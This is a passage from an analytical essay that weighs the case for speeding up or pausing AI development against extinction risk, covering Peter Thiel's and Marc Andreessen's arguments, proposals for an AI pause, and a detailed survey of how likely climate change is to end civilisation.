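| Every doubling of income adds about 0.7 points | 40 years | 33% |
| The first doubling adds 0.5 points, and each later one adds half as much as the last | 4.5 years | 4% |

In the first case, incomes grow about 55-fold and people keep benefiting from the growth. In the second, the score can never rise above 7 however rich people become, so the planner soon gains little from more growth but could still lose everything to extinction. The two planners make the same forecasts about growth and extinction and differ only in how much they think wealth improves a life.

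Jones also found that the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces deaths from other causes. Extra income is worth less the more a person already has, but extra years of life need not lose value in this way. If every year counts equally, doubling the length of a life doubles its value at any income, which alone would outweigh an extinction risk of up to 50 per cent. A person who expects superintelligence to make people richer but not to lengthen their lives therefore has much less reason to hurry.

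## The fear of stagnation and world government

Someone who doesn't expect superintelligence to lengthen lives may still want it soon to keep society stable. In 2009, Thiel feared a late singularity for this reason. Since then he has also come to fear that people trying to prevent disasters will create a world government that stops technology altogether.

### Promises that need growth

Thiel spoke a year after the 2008 financial crash. According to The New Atlantis, he told the audience that the underlying crisis was in technology, not housing or credit. His argument has four steps.

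1. All credit is a claim on the future, and borrowers can easily meet those claims only if the economy keeps growing.
2. Rich countries have already borrowed and made promises on the assumption that it will.
3. Only rapid technical progress can make countries that are already rich grow fast enough.
4. If growth falls short, people will not get what they were promised, and society will become unstable.

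Simple arithmetic supports the link between debt and growth. Suppose a government owes as much as its country earns in a year and pays 3 per cent interest. If the economy also grows by 3 per cent, the government can borrow to pay the interest without increasing the debt relative to national income. If growth falls to 1 per cent, the government has to find about 2 per cent of national income every year, from higher taxes or lower spending, to stop the debt from outgrowing the economy.

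Thiel's own illustration was less careful. According to Bailey in Reason, he warned that without fast growth Americans might have to save 40 per cent of their incomes and retire at 80. A woman who earns a constant wage from the age of 22, retires at 65, dies at 85 and wants to spend the same amount every year needs to save about 15 per cent of her income if her savings earn 3 per cent after inflation. If they earn nothing, she needs to save about 32 per cent, which is a hardship. But she could still save 40 per cent and retire at 60, or save 8 per cent and retire at 80. She would need to save 40 per cent and work until 80 only if she also had to pay for other people's debts or pensions.

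It is harder to show that slow growth leads to instability. Japan has grown slowly since the early 1990s and its government owes more than twice the national income, yet it remains a stable democracy, helped by very low interest rates. *Going to Extremes* (2016), by the economists Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, covers more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries over 140 years. It found that far-right parties increased their vote share by about 30 per cent on average after a financial crisis, with no similar effect after ordinary recessions. This supports Thiel's worry about credit, but not the broader claim that a slow economy is enough to destabilise politics.

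### Pay and working hours since 1973

Thiel also argued that ordinary Americans had felt the effects of slow progress. He said that people had once expected to become rich and bored, but that wages after inflation had not risen since 1973 and Americans worked many more hours a year.

He was right about wages on one common measure. Drew DeSilver of the Pew Research Center calculated in 2018 that the average hourly wage, then $22.65, bought less than the January 1973 average of $4.03, which was worth $23.68 in 2018 dollars. These figures cover most workers below management level, but they leave out health insurance and other benefits, as a reader of The New Atlantis objected. The economist Martin Feldstein included benefits in *Did Wages Reflect Growth in Productivity?* (2008) and found that average pay rose about as fast as output per hour, which doubled between 1970 and 2006.

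Feldstein's average includes very high earners. In a 2015 paper for the Economic Policy Institute, Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel found that a typical worker's pay, including benefits, rose by about 9 per cent between 1973 and 2014, while productivity rose by more than 70 per cent. So Thiel was nearly right about typical workers, but the cause he gave explains only part of the problem. The economy grew a good deal, but most of the gains went to other people, and the same might happen with faster technical progress.

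The claim about hours looks wrong for individual workers. The same reader said average yearly hours fell from 1,888 in 1973 to 1,792 in 2008. He gave no source, but OECD figures also show a fall. Many families did work more in total, because the share of women in the labour force rose from about 45 to 60 per cent over the same period.

Thiel has better evidence that technical progress itself slowed down. Economists often measure it by *total factor productivity*, the part of economic growth that more workers and equipment do not explain. Robert Gordon estimates in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that this productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1920 and 1970, and at less than a third of that rate from 1970 to 1994. Its growth recovered for a decade as computers spread and then slowed again.

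### What happens when growth ends

The New Atlantis's blogger asked Thiel what would happen when growth reached its limits. Thiel answered that there might be another collapse like that of the previous two years, and that people would have to deal with it then. The blogger later wished he had asked why speeding up innovation was so important if a collapse was coming anyway.

Growth has to end at some point. An economy that grew by 3 per cent a year for a thousand years would become about seven trillion times as large. Thiel could reply that a later collapse is better than an earlier one, just as a doctor is right to save a patient who will eventually die of something else. Another reader suggested that a more intelligent civilisation could also deflect a meteor or stop a pandemic. This is a fair argument for speed but, as the blogger replied, Thiel's talk was about economic collapse.

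A more serious difficulty is that credit fails when growth is lower than people expected, even if it is quite high. If lenders and governments expected slow growth, they could lend and promise less. Thiel's argument therefore supports cautious promises as well as fast technology. The blogger compared the argument to that of a poker player who says his pair of threes should beat a flush because he has already set aside the winnings for next month's rent. This is a little unfair, since countries can't easily cancel pensions that people have spent forty years paying for, but they can make smaller promises to the next generation.

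### From debt to the Antichrist

Thiel still blames political disorder on slow progress. At the Aspen Ideas Festival in the summer of 2026, he debated the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who said the greatest danger was abandoning democratic institutions. Walters (2026), in *Peter Thiel in Aspen*, reported Thiel's reply that these institutions now cause paralysis and that decades of stagnation have made Western politics less stable. Thiel has also argued that if an economy stops growing, one group can gain only at another's expense, and that this pushes a society towards autocracy.

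In a June 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, Thiel put more emphasis on the opposite process, where a powerful government causes the stagnation. He said, as quoted by d'Ancona in The New World, that people who talk about existential risks should also consider "another type of a bad singularity", a worldwide totalitarian state. He thinks people's usual political answer to every existential risk is world government, so fear of disaster could bring such a state to power.

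Thiel calls this state, or its ruler, the Antichrist, after the deceiver who appears before the end of the world in Christian teaching. In an earlier Hoover Institution interview, he described the Antichrist as someone who aspires to dominate the world and create a single state. An atheist could still accept the political argument, which is that people frightened of a catastrophe might give a government powers that it would never return.

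Thiel has fairly modest expectations for AI. He told Douthat that it was roughly as important as the internet in the late 1990s, and that he wasn't sure it would be enough to end the stagnation. But he sees little progress anywhere else, so he thinks stopping AI would remove the best remaining chance of growth.

Peter Thiel developed the idea in four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025, and several news organisations obtained or quoted leaked recordings. Gizmodo reports that in the first lecture he called the modern Antichrist "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and said it was someone like "Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* reports that he later added Nick Bostrom and called all three "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for world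 government to stop science.

### One threat or three

Thunberg, Yudkowsky and Bostrom disagree about what is most dangerous. Thunberg campaigns mainly against climate change and Yudkowsky against superintelligence, while Bostrom's 2002 list of ways humanity could suddenly die out put runaway warming last. Thiel can still treat them as one threat because he ranks the political response, which he expects to be the same whether people fear warming or machines. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Thiel connects climate treaties and coordinated pauses in AI development as parts of one system that a future tyrant could take over, with the activists helping out of naivety rather than malice.

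The three do not want to "stop all science." When Thunberg appeared before the US Congress in 2019, she submitted a report by the United Nations climate panel as her testimony and asked the members to listen to the scientists. Yudkowsky wants to stop one technology and has high hopes for another, genetic enhancement.

Bostrom is a better example for Thiel, though still not a good one. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he imagines that someone discovers an easy way for individuals to destroy cities. Civilisation might then survive only with extremely effective policing and much stronger global governance. But he presents this as a hypothesis, doubts that anyone could halt technological development in general, and warns that a tyrant could use such powers. In 2002, he gave a stable world government that stops technological progress as an example of an existential disaster, and this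 is almost exactly what Thiel fears.

Thiel might answer that people can build a world state without intending to. In the interview with Douthat, he pointed out that other countries tend to defer to American regulators on new drugs and nuclear reactors, so a national agency can have worldwide effects. SpaceDaily reports that he also mentioned tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions in the lectures. These examples show that rules can spread across borders, but governments can leave treaties and approve their own medicines. In a second article, *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked*, Lichtenberg (2026) points out that countries carry out the Paris climate agreement through their own parliaments and courts, and that voters can remove the governments responsible.

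Critics also point to Thiel's interests. He co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, and Lichtenberg thinks it is too convenient that Thiel's Antichrist resembles everyone who might regulate his investments. Thiel's interests are a reason to check his evidence carefully, but they don't make him wrong. The complaint in The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror* is more damaging, because it concerns the outcome he says he fears. A permanent tyranny would need to watch its subjects, and technology like Palantir's could help it do so. Faster progress may therefore make a world state easier to run, even if it also makes one harder to justify.

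Thiel admits that his own solution has a similar problem. He sees the United States as the main power holding back a world state, but also as the country most likely to become one, because the strength needed to resist such a state would also be enough to rule it.

### Andreessen's charge of murder

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, ranked delay among the worst outcomes for a simpler reason. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that deaths AI could have prevented if it had not been blocked are "a form of murder". Like Thiel, he treats the two movements as one, listing "existential risk" and "sustainability" together as names for a sixty-year campaign against technology.

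Andreessen's claim includes the people whom AI might save but not those it might kill, while Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch a superintelligence includes both. Andreessen leaves out deaths caused by AI because he thinks there will be none. In another essay from 2023, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argues that AI is computer code that people own and control, with no goals of its own, and so will not decide to kill anyone. If he is right, delaying a medically useful AI does lead to deaths and prevents none. But his severe moral language depends on this forecast, which many AI researchers reject.

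Andreessen does not appear to have withdrawn the claim. In 2025 his firm helped fund Leading the Future, a political campaign group that opposes strict regulation of AI.

### Delay as a price worth paying

Most of the people Thiel and Andreessen oppose also think that a future without advanced AI would be a great loss. Their case for delay is that people can resume work after an unnecessary pause but cannot recover from extinction. They accept later cures and slower growth in return for a better chance that the cures and growth come at all.

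They disagree about how long the delay should be. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt that could last decades, although they still hope for superintelligence eventually. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, treated a limited delay as worth accepting. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Tuddenham (2026) in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, Amodei asked the industry to slow the rate at which its models gain new abilities so that safety work can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported him. All three run companies that profit from AI, so general hostility to technology is a poor explanation for their position.

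Even this limited proposal would worry Thiel because it includes global cooperation. According to a September 2026 report by the news agency ANI, Amodei's plan also calls for outside evaluators working inside AI companies and coordination within the industry. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. A company can withdraw from such a promise fairly easily, but an international agreement would be harder to leave, which is partly why people want one.

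Yudkowsky and Soares would go much further. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that nobody be allowed to keep more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. A body that enforced this would need the power to find computers anywhere on Earth, with no fixed date for giving that power up. It would not be a world government, since it would have no say over schools, taxes or most science. Still, Thiel's fear is much more reasonable when applied to this plan than to Amodei's.

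### Could a pause become permanent?

How much this danger matters depends on what the pause would achieve. Let *p* be the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI without a pause, and Δ the amount by which a pause would reduce it. Let *s* be the probability that the pause never ends, and *k* the value of the resulting stagnant future as a fraction of a full one. Leaving aside the cost of the waiting itself, which is tiny on the total view, the pause is worthwhile if

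*s* < Δ / (1 − *p* + Δ − *k*).

The table applies this to some invented cases and gives the highest acceptable probability that the pause becomes permanent.

| Risk of catastrophe without and with a pause | Stagnant future worth nothing | Stagnant future worth half of a full one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 19% | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| 20% and 10% | 11% | 25% |
| 95% and 50% | 90% | any probability |

Someone who thinks, like Andreessen, that AI is not very dangerous should reject a pause even if it is quite unlikely to become permanent, while someone as worried as Yudkowsky should accept one that will probably never end. The cruel world government that Thiel imagines might be worse than nothing, which would make *k* negative. If that government were as bad as a full future is good, the 11 per cent in the middle row would fall to about 5 per cent.

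People who fear permanent stagnation often cite nuclear power. American regulators approved no new reactors from the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 until 2012. Regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because the public blames them for an accident at a plant they approved but hardly notices the benefits lost when they reject one. But orders for reactors had nearly stopped before the accident, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected, so regulation was not the only cause.

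Supporters of delay also have precedents, though some of these help the other side. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months on the most powerful AI systems. The letter listed human cloning, inheritable changes to human genes, eugenics and gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous) as dangerous technologies that society had already paused. Most countries still forbid cloning people, and few people would want any government to resume eugenics, so these examples show that societies can stop a technology but not that they will later resume it. Gain-of-function research is a better precedent because the American government stopped funding some of it in 2014 and allowed funding again in 2017.

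The best example of a pause that ended is probably the one on research into recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. Leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments in 1974, met at Asilomar in California the following February to agree on safety rules, and then went back to work. Governments later relaxed many of the rules as the experiments proved safer than people had feared. But the biologists had a clear idea of what they needed to contain and could learn from small experiments. There is no agreed test for whether a superintelligence would be safe, so it would be harder to decide when an AI pause should end.

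Competition makes a permanent pause less likely. Companies could earn enormous sums by resuming work, and governments would worry that rivals were cheating. Thiel relies on this point when he criticises Pope Leo XIV, who has called for more international regulation of AI. At Aspen he argued that Americans might listen to the pope but China would not, so only one side would slow down. That would be a good objection to a weak agreement, but it does not fit easily with the fear of a world state, because a pause that China can ignore does not amount to world government.

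A voluntary slowdown of the kind Amodei proposes is therefore more likely to end too early than to last forever. A treaty strong enough to bind both China and the United States would risk lasting too long, because the monitoring that stopped either country from cheating could also keep the pause going after it had served its purpose. Governments could write an expiry date into the treaty, so that anyone who wanted to continue would have to win a new vote. This would help, but it would not guarantee that the pause ended. In 1979 President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran that lapses unless the president renews it each year, and every president since has renewed it.

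## How likely climate change is to end civilisation

The main scientific assessments of climate change predict enormous damage and do not predict human extinction. Public arguments about it often mix up four claims:

- Climate change will cause great harm.
- It could make some societies collapse.
- It could make civilisation collapse everywhere and for good.
- It could kill everyone.

The evidence gets weaker further down the list. The first claim is already true. Climate Action Tracker, a research group that compares governments' promises with their policies, counts more than 50,000 deaths in Europe in the summer of 2026 among the recent effects of climate change in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). But only the last two outcomes would be existential catastrophes, and whether they happen depends largely on how hot the world gets.

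### Warming by 2100

In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated that the world could warm by 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100 under current policies, with further warming afterwards, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Climate Action Tracker's estimates are similar.

| Assumption | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker |
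|---|---|---|
| Current policies continue | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| Countries keep their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Countries also meet all their net-zero targets | 2.1°C | 1.9°C |

These figures are less precise than they look. UNEP also gave 2.8°C for current policies in its 2025 report. Tandon and Keating (2025) explain in *UNEP* that warming had a 66 per cent chance of staying below that level. If the new figure has the same meaning, there is a one-in-three chance of more than 2.8°C even if policies continue as UNEP expects. Climate Action Tracker gives a range of about 2.2 to 3.4°C around its estimate. Another UN report, which PBS covered in September, put warming under current policies at 2.6°C.

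Health Policy Watch reports that human activity has already caused nearly 1.4°C of warming and is adding about a quarter of a degree per decade. The World Meteorological Organization estimates a three-in-four chance that the average for 2026 to 2030 will exceed 1.5°C. If warming continued at the current rate, it would reach about 3.25°C by 2100, so the estimates for current policies imply that it will slow only a little.

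The outlook was once worse. According to Tandon and Keating, the policies in force when countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015 would have led to just under 4°C of warming. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* lowered the estimate for current policies from 3.1 to 2.8°C, although 0.1°C of that drop came from a change of method. In 2026 that estimate did not fall again, and the estimate for countries' pledges rose from 2.3–2.5°C to 2.6°C. Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the report, attributed the worse outlook to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to higher estimates of past emissions, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*.

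Even very fast emissions cuts would not keep warming below 1.5°C. In UNEP's best case, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and then declines, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Warming this century is likely to be between a little under 2°C and somewhat over 3°C, while most arguments about extinction concern much higher temperatures.

### A runaway greenhouse

The most extreme possibility is a runaway greenhouse effect, which may be what heated Venus. Bostrom put it last among sudden disasters in 2002. A planet's temperature is stable when it gives off as much energy as it absorbs from the sun. If something warms the surface, the surface radiates more heat, which normally restores the balance. But warm air also holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas. In a very hot and humid atmosphere, the vapour blocks so much heat that the amount escaping to space reaches a limit,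 however hot the surface becomes. If the planet absorbs more sunlight than that limit, it keeps heating up until its oceans evaporate.

Colin Goldblatt and colleagues calculated in *Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates* (2013) that the Earth, with a humid atmosphere, can radiate at most about 282 watts per square metre to space. It absorbs about 240 from sunlight. Extra carbon dioxide makes the surface hotter, but the planet can still reach a new balance as long as it absorbs less than the limit. Warming could narrow the gap, because melting ice exposes darker surfaces and a more humid atmosphere absorbs more sunlight. Goldblatt and colleagues concluded that greenhouse gases could trigger a runaway greenhouse effect in theory, but that human emissions are probably insufficient.

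The Earth's history also suggests that a runaway greenhouse effect is unlikely. About 50 million years ago, the world was at least 10°C warmer than in pre-industrial times, but the oceans remained. The sun was slightly fainter then, so this is strong evidence but not proof.

A less extreme version would still be deadly. In a simulation published in 2016 by Max Popp and colleagues, a planet covered entirely by water jumped to average sea temperatures above 57°C when carbon dioxide reached about 1,500 parts per million. The present level is about 430, and a typical path to 2.7°C of warming leads to about 600 by 2100. The real Earth may also have had well over 1,000 parts per million during that warm period without making the jump. A planet with no land is probably a poor guide to the exact threshold, but the simulation does show that much depends on how clouds behave, which scientists find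 hard to model.

### Heat and harvests

People could die out at temperatures far below those of a runaway greenhouse. The body loses heat mainly by sweating, which works badly in humid air. Scientists therefore measure heat stress by the *wet-bulb temperature*, the reading on a thermometer wrapped in a wet cloth. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, even a healthy person resting in the shade with plenty of water will overheat and die within hours.

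Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (2010) that some regions would begin to pass this limit at about 7°C of global warming. At 11 to 12°C, they would include the places where most people now live. By UNEP's figures, five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate add about 0.1°C to peak warming, so getting from 1.4 to 7°C would take about 280 years at that rate. If the climate is 50% more sensitive than this implies, it would take just under 190 years. Both estimates assume that warming keeps rising in proportion to emissions, which may not be true at such high temperatures.

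The 35°C limit may be too high. In a 2022 experiment by Daniel Vecellio and colleagues, healthy young adults did very light activity in a heated chamber. Their body temperatures began to rise steadily at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31°C in humid conditions, and at lower wet-bulb temperatures in dry heat. Old and sick people would be in danger sooner, although the result does not mean that all the young adults would have died at 31°C. Billions of people could face such conditions for part of the year at warming levels likely this century.

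However, heat would cause extinction only if it were unsurvivable everywhere. Even with 12°C of warming, people could live in the far north, the far south and the mountains, and others could survive with air conditioning as long as they had electricity. Food shortages are therefore a more serious threat than heat alone.

*Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation* (Hultgren et al., 2025) estimated that each extra degree of warming would reduce the world's output of staple crops by about 120 kilocalories per person per day. Warming from 1.4 to 2.8°C would therefore reduce it by about 170 kilocalories. The world's food supply is close to 3,000 kilocalories per person per day, so such a loss could cause a great deal of hunger in poor countries without threatening the survival of humanity. But prices could rise much more than the average loss suggests if several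 major exporters had bad harvests in the same year and governments banned exports.

Experts disagree about how extreme warming would affect farming. James Hansen and colleagues calculated in 2013 that burning all the fossil fuels could warm the land by about 20°C on average and end grain production in almost all farming regions. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill wrote that even 15°C of warming would not exceed the lethal limits for crops in most regions. Several climate scientists rejected this when the writer Émile P. Torres consulted them for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. MacAskill's claim is also rather narrow, because a farm can fail long before the heat kills its plants. Drought, pests and heat that makes outdoor work unsafe would all reduce the harvest.

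### How much tipping points would add

A *tipping point* is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing even if temperatures stop rising. For example, as an ice sheet melts, its surface sinks to a lower altitude, where the air is warmer, so it melts faster. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (2022). The table gives their best estimates of the thresholds for some of the largest systems, with ranges in brackets.

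| Change | Warming that triggers it | Time it takes | Effect on global temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Greenland ice sheet melts | 1.5°C (0.8–3) | 10,000 years | +0.13°C |
| The West Antarctic ice sheet collapses | 1.5°C (1–3) | 2,000 years | +0.05°C |
| The Amazon rainforest dies back | 3.5°C (2–6) | 100 years | +0.1 to 0.2°C |
| Northern permafrost collapses | 4°C (3–6) | 50 years | +0.2 to 0.4°C |
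| The main Atlantic current system shuts down | 4°C (1.4–8) | 50 years | −0.5°C |

If the first four tipping points were all crossed, they would add less than 1°C in total, much of it over thousands of years. They would make a world at 2.8°C considerably worse but would not by themselves raise it to 10°C. The two ice sheets would melt so slowly that people would have many generations to move away from the coast, but they would eventually raise the sea by about 10 metres, enough to flood many of the world's largest cities.

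The Atlantic current carries heat northwards. Its shutdown would lower the global temperature only slightly, but it would still be dangerous because northern Europe would become much colder and tropical rains would shift. The *Global Tipping Points Report* (2023) warns that a shutdown combined with global warming could halve the area where wheat and maize can grow. If this took 50 years, farmers and governments would have some time to adapt, but they would have to feed billions of people while their best land was failing.

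Low clouds over the subtropical oceans reflect a lot of sunlight, and losing them is a possible tipping point that could add far more heat. Tapio Schneider and colleagues found in a 2019 simulation that these clouds break up when carbon dioxide exceeds about 1,200 parts per million, which adds about 8°C to the warming that has occurred by then. The threshold is uncertain because the simulation covered only a small patch of cloud and represented the rest of the climate very simply. It is also about twice the level that current policies would probably produce by 2100. People would have to burn fossil fuels heavily well into the next century to reach it, unless the land and oceans began to release much more carbon than scientists expect.

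### Collapse, and recovery from it

Climate change could destroy some societies long before it threatened everyone. Low-lying island states may lose most of their land to the sea. Tuvalu has already signed a treaty under which Australia admits up to 280 of its citizens a year, out of a population of about 10,000. So a country can become uninhabitable without the violence and hunger that people usually associate with collapse.

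The Maya abandoned many of their great cities in the southern lowlands between about 800 and 1000 AD. In 2018, Nicholas Evans and colleagues estimated from lake sediments that yearly rainfall had fallen by about half during the droughts of that period. War and political rivalry also contributed, so drought alone does not explain the abandonment. Other Maya cities grew in the north, and several million people speak Mayan languages today.

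Historians may also have paid too much attention to collapses. *Towards a rigorous understanding of societal responses to climate change* (2021), by Dagomar Degroot and colleagues, describes societies that coped with past cold periods by trading, migrating or changing how they governed themselves. Those changes in climate were much smaller than the warming likely this century, so these successes are only limited reassurance.

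In *Climate change and the threat to civilization* (2022), Daniel Steel, Tyler DesRoches and Kian Mintz-Woo distinguish between a few local collapses, a "broken world" in which some cities and national governments survive but struggle to cope, and a global collapse. A broken world would be terrible to live in, but even a global collapse would be an existential catastrophe only if nobody ever rebuilt civilisation.

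People might not rebuild after a collapse, for several reasons. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that the climate would remain hot for thousands of years. Earlier generations have also used up the most accessible coal and metal ores, and people first took up farming in the unusually stable climate of the past 12,000 years. But survivors would start with domesticated crops, books and huge amounts of scrap metal, which the first farmers lacked. Past civilisations have often recovered or been replaced by others, but no past collapse was global, so nobody has good data on how often a whole world recovers.

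### One in a thousand, or one in a hundred thousand

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated that climate change had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, and unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests) about a 1 in 10 chance. He reached the climate figure by examining how warming might end humanity. He found no likely way, but could not rule out some effect that scientists had misjudged or failed to imagine.

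Ord had no model for the AI figure either. He started from what he took to be the general view of experts, that AI had about an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within a century. His 1 in 10 therefore implies about a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if such systems arrive. He said each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if the AI figure were three times too high and the climate figure three times too low, AI would still be about eleven times as dangerous. But both figures are personal judgements, and they could be further off than Ord allowed for.

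In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Toby Ord thought that the risk from climate change had fallen, because very high emissions had become less likely and scientists had narrowed the range of warming expected from a given amount of carbon dioxide. In 2021 the UN climate panel narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The new range also made very mild warming less likely, but the upper end matters most for extinction.

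John Halstead, a researcher who had worked on background material for MacAskill's book, made a lower estimate in *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022), a report of more than 400 pages. He considered how much carbon people might emit, how much warming would follow, and whether heat, crop failure or tipping points could kill everyone. He tried several models and struggled to get the direct risk of extinction above 1 in 100,000 over all time. His estimate of the indirect risk, mostly from war between great powers, was also roughly 1 in 100,000, though he struggled to get that risk above 1 in 1,000.

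Halstead's and Ord's estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ord's 1 in 1,000 covers one century and includes permanent collapse as well as extinction, while Halstead's direct figure covers only extinction, but over all time. The rest of the difference probably comes from how much probability each gives to unknown risks. Halstead examines the known ways climate change could cause extinction and rules out nearly all of them, whereas much of Ord's figure accounts for ways that nobody has identified.

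Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg had explained in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) why very small estimates need this sort of allowance. Suppose a careful calculation puts the risk at 1 in 100,000, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the calculation is badly wrong, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011,

or about 1 in 9,000. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. This argument makes it hard to defend any extremely low figure for a complicated process, but it does not help anyone choose the 1 per cent or the 1 in 100. It also applies to reassuring estimates of other risks, including those from AI.

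### "Climate Endgame" and its critics

The best-known case for taking the worst outcomes more seriously is *Climate Endgame* (2022), by Luke Kemp and ten colleagues. They argue that scientists know too little about extreme warming to dismiss extinction, though they do not claim it is likely. They also think it prudent to study the worst cases, because those would do the most damage.

Kemp and colleagues' evidence that high levels of warming are neglected includes work by Florian Jehn and colleagues, who counted how often the UN climate panel's reports mention each level of warming. The reports mentioned warming of 3°C or more much less often than its probability seemed to justify. Kemp and colleagues propose research on four subjects: mass extinctions, how warming could kill large numbers of people, the weak points of societies, and how to study all this together with other global dangers.

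Kemp and colleagues are particularly worried about chains of failures. For instance, a heatwave might ruin a harvest, and the resulting food prices might bring down a government that was preventing a civil war. Refugees and lost trade could then weaken neighbouring countries. Most estimates of climate damage treat each effect separately and would leave out such a chain. Kemp and colleagues also calculated that about 2 billion people could live in places with an average yearly temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with 30 million now. Two nuclear powers would be among the countries affected.

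Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022). They argued that researchers already rely too heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions, so extreme climate change is hardly neglected. The figure of 2 billion comes from such a scenario, in which yearly emissions roughly double by 2100.

Kemp and colleagues replied in print that catastrophic risks are neglected, plausible and safe to study. They and their critics disagree partly about what counts as studying them. Hundreds of papers estimate crop yields or flooding under very high emissions, but far fewer assess whether states would survive these effects. Warming could also be high without extreme emissions, because the climate may be more sensitive than scientists expect.

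Later work partly supports each side. In *Quantifying the human cost of global warming* (2023), Kemp's co-author Tim Lenton and other colleagues estimated that if warming reached 2.7°C, about 2 billion people would still live in places with a yearly average temperature above 29°C late in this century. So a number this large does not depend on implausible emissions, although it would be reached later. But people can survive such temperatures, as they already do in the Sahel and around the Persian Gulf, and how well they live depends greatly on how rich they are.

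Burgess and his co-authors are right that anyone who describes a frightening scenario should also say how likely it is. But Kemp and colleagues can fairly answer that nobody can estimate the probability of a chain of failures that nobody has studied. Their paper is a better argument for research than for any particular level of risk, and it gives no reason to raise Ord's estimate from 1 in 1,000 to, say, 1 in 10.

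### War and other indirect risks

Climate change may do more to end civilisation by making other disasters more likely than by heat or hunger. Most of the evidence concerns war. *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019), by Katharine Mach and colleagues, reports the judgements of 11 experts who had often disagreed with one another. They agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries, but thought that poverty, weak government and a history of violence mattered much more. On average, they estimated a 13 per cent chance that 2°C of warming would substantially increase the risk of conflict, and a 26 per cent chance at 4°C.

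Syria's civil war shows how hard it is to tell whether climate change helped cause a conflict, even after the event. Colin Kelley and colleagues argued in 2015 that human-caused warming had made the drought of 2007 to 2010 two to three times as likely, and that the drought drove as many as 1.5 million people from the countryside into cities before the war. Jan Selby and colleagues disputed this in 2017, arguing that far fewer people had moved because of the drought, that government farming policy was also to blame, and that there was no good evidence that these migrants had started the uprising.

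A nuclear war might threaten civilisation in a way that a civil war does not. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that smoke from a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could cool the world enough to starve about 2 billion people, and that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than 5 billion. India and Pakistan depend on the same rivers, which are partly fed by melting glaciers. In April 2025 India suspended the treaty that divides the water between them, after a terrorist attack rather than a drought. Climate change could still make such a dispute more dangerous, even if it did not appear to be the cause.

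Warming could add to other dangers. As wild mammals move to cooler places, they meet new species and exchange viruses, some of which might later infect people. Governments might try to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war or some other disaster stopped the spraying for long enough, the warming it had prevented over decades would arrive within a few years, while people were already struggling to cope with the disaster.

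An example with invented figures shows what this does to an overall estimate. It includes only one indirect route, a large nuclear war.

| | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a large nuclear war this century | 10% | 10% |
| Share of that chance due to climate change | 1% | 20% |
| Chance that such a war ends civilisation for good | 0.1% | 10% |
| Risk that climate change adds | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 |

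The high result is 2,000 times the low one, although both start from the same chance of war. Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk and the highest figure he could reach both fall between them. More climate science would do little to narrow the range, because the uncertainty is mostly about how leaders behave in a crisis and how well survivors rebuild. Ord's 1 in 1,000 excludes these indirect effects. He treated climate change separately as a "risk factor", something that increases other risks.

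The second row of the table is especially hard to defend, because causes often can't be divided into separate shares. Suppose a war happens only if there is both a severe drought and an arms race. Preventing either would prevent the war, so a climate researcher and an arms-control expert could each correctly attribute the whole risk to their own subject. A ranking of dangers that included both estimates would count the same war twice.

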